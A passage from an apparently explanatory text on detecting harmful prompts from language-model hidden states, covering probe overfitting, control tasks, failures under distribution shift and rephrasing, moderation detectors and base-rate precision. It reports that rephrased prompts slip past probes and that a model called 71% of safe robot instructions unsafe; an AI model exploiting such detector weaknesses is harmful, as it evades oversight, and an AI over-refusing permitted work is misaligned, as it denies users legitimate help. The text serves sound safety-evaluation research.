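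Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested such directions on a wide range of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The test texts included difficult cases in which an ambiguous word had a different meaning from the concept. To score a text, the researchers multiplied each token's hidden state by the direction and took the highest result. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. (A partial rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defends sparse autoencoders as a steering method, so it doesn't affect the comparison of detectors.)

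PCA had a disadvantage in this benchmark that it does not have in the usual plots, because Wu and colleagues fitted it only to the texts that expressed the concept. Subtracting the mean of those texts removed what they had in common, which a detector needs, so PC1 might describe genre or length instead. The benchmark also includes a variant that pairs states at random from both classes and applies PCA to the differences. About half of those pairs contain one state from each class, so the difference between the classes can contribute to the first component, as it can when PCA is fitted to both groups.

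### Perfect separation by chance

A supervised direction has its own weakness. Suppose that a researcher has 600 prompts with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and wants a probe to give every harmful prompt a score of +1 and every harmless one a score of −1. The probe has to satisfy

*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ for *i* = 1, …, 600,

where *yᵢ* is the desired score. These are 600 equations with 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights in *w* and the constant *b*. If the points are in general position, meaning that there are no special dependencies between them, a solution exists for any choice of labels. The probe could separate the prompts perfectly even if a coin toss had decided which ones to call harmful. Its accuracy on the prompts used to train it is therefore worthless as evidence, and only tests on other prompts count.

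More data makes such accidents less likely. With random labels, the chance of perfect separation falls to one half when there are about twice as many points as dimensions, or roughly 8,200 points for 4,096 dimensions. Saglam and colleagues therefore left out scientific fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts when they tested whether topics were separable. The fields they kept had at least 14,560 abstracts each, so perfect separation between two of them is unlikely to be accidental, even without held-out data.

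A line drawn on two principal components is much less prone to this problem. It can divide 600 points in general position in only 359,402 of about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible ways, and PCA chooses the plane without using the labels. A clean division in the plot is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, unless the researcher tried many layers or components and kept the best. The division may still be due to differences in wording or topic.

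Reducing the states to 200 components, as in the robot study's baseline, gives less protection against overfitting. The study's first test had 413 tasks, with about 330 available for training at a time. In 200 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 330 points with random labels almost every time.

### Control tasks and unused information

Held-out prompts don't rule out every kind of memorisation. If a probe learns that a particular word belongs to the harmful class, it will also classify new prompts with that word correctly. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. A control task gives each word a random label and uses it for every occurrence of that word, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real task and the control task, then subtracts the control accuracy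 from the real accuracy. The difference is called selectivity, and high selectivity means that memorisation explains little of the result.

The household-robot study includes a control of this type. The researchers wrote 10,000 instructions to put one of 48 objects in one of 38 places, where the danger depends on the combination. The words alone and the tokens' starting vectors predicted danger no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.497 and 0.500, while a probe on layer 25 of Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.905. But when the researchers reassigned the labels so that they were unrelated to physics, the same kind of probe still reached 0.735, because it could memorise combinations of object and place.

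They then tested each probe only on combinations it had not seen in training. The score fell to 0.718 for the real labels and 0.398 for the control. The control scored below 0.5 because each object has about as many safe as unsafe combinations, so holding out an unsafe one leaves mostly safe ones to learn from, and the probe guesses wrong. The gap between the two scores is good evidence that the hidden state carries some information about physical danger, although the researchers had chosen layer 25 using the easier test.

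Even a probe that passes such a test shows only that the information is present, and the later layers may not use it. On 2,000 of the instructions, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.671 (the average of its detection rate and the share of safe instructions that it passed). When the researchers asked the same model directly whether each instruction was safe, its balanced accuracy was only 0.577, and it called 71% of the safe ones unsafe. The model's answers apparently made little use of information that a probe could find, though they might have used more of it if the question had been worded differently.

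In preliminary experiments, Saglam and colleagues moved the hidden states of malicious requests along the line from the harmful cluster to the benign one, and the model produced gibberish instead of compliant answers. The difference between the clusters was useful for classification, but it did not act as a simple switch between refusing and answering. This matters more for explaining refusals than for detecting malicious requests. A detector could still become less reliable after retraining, however, because retraining might change a signal the model doesn't use without visibly changing its replies.

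### When the data change

Most detectors do well on prompts like those used to train them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained probes on final-layer, last-token states from seven models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models.

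| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
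| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The drop ranges from 4 to 99 percentage points across models, and larger models did no better. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether or not they were harmful. One possible reason is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, unlike AdvBench and much of Alpaca, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

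Other tests also suggest that the probes respond to wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the first layer, where the model has done hardly any processing, reached 97.9% accuracy on data similar to its training data but 23.3% on AdvBench. The probes flagged most of the innocuous versions of the harmful prompts, but when gpt-4o rephrased those versions, accuracy rose from 20.6–36.5% to 82.7–100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts.

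These accuracies all depend on a fixed threshold. Harmful prompts from a new collection might still score higher than harmless ones while falling below the threshold set on the old data. The probe's scores would then still be useful with a new threshold. Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would distinguish this case from a complete loss of information. In SALLIE, a new threshold alone raised F1 on images from 0.50 to 0.99 in Phi-3.5 and from 0.68 to 0.98 in Gemma-4, a model that played no part in choosing the detector's other settings. It didn't help in SmolVLM2, so the threshold is not always the problem.

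More varied training data also seem to help a great deal. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on WildGuardMix, which includes both plain and adversarial prompts. At each layer, the detector compares the last-token state's Mahalanobis distances to the safe and harmful centres and converts them into a probability. The final score is a weighted sum over layers, and training sets many of the weights to zero. The researchers stabilise the inverse covariance matrix with a ridge-type estimate, so they don't need to discard directions first.

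The detector's average F1 over eight test sets was between 86.0 and 90.2 (out of 100) for four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. WildGuard, the best of the dedicated safety classifiers, averaged 88.9. On HarmBench, where the probes of Wang and colleagues had missed most requests, the detector's F1 was at least 98.5. It did worse on ToxicChat, with F1 between 64 and 77.

Using several layers explains only part of this success. Two earlier methods based on hidden states averaged between 82 and 87 when Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained them on the same data, so the choice of training data probably matters more. Two of the eight test sets are also closely related to the training set, which favours all three methods. The results show that hidden-state detectors do not always fail on new datasets. They do not show that the detectors recognise harm independently of wording, because a broad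 training set also covers more of the ways people phrase harmful requests.

### One harmful request in a thousand

Test sets usually contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does. Harmful prompts made up 71% of the WildJailbreak test above. Suppose instead that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, close to the overall rates in that test. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful, called precision, is

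95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Lowering the false alarm rate raises precision much more than catching the last few harmful requests could.

| False alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |

Azov and colleagues chose their thresholds with this in mind, allowing at most 0.1% false alarms on the validation data. But on Gemma-3's test text the rate was 6%, about 60 times the limit. Saglam and colleagues had no false alarms on 1,000 direct benign prompts, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would put precision at about 24%.

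A precision of 1.9% would be unacceptable if the system refused every flagged request, because about 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. The detector could still serve as a first filter, sending 5,090 of the 100,000 requests to a slower, more accurate check and missing 5 of the 100 harmful ones.
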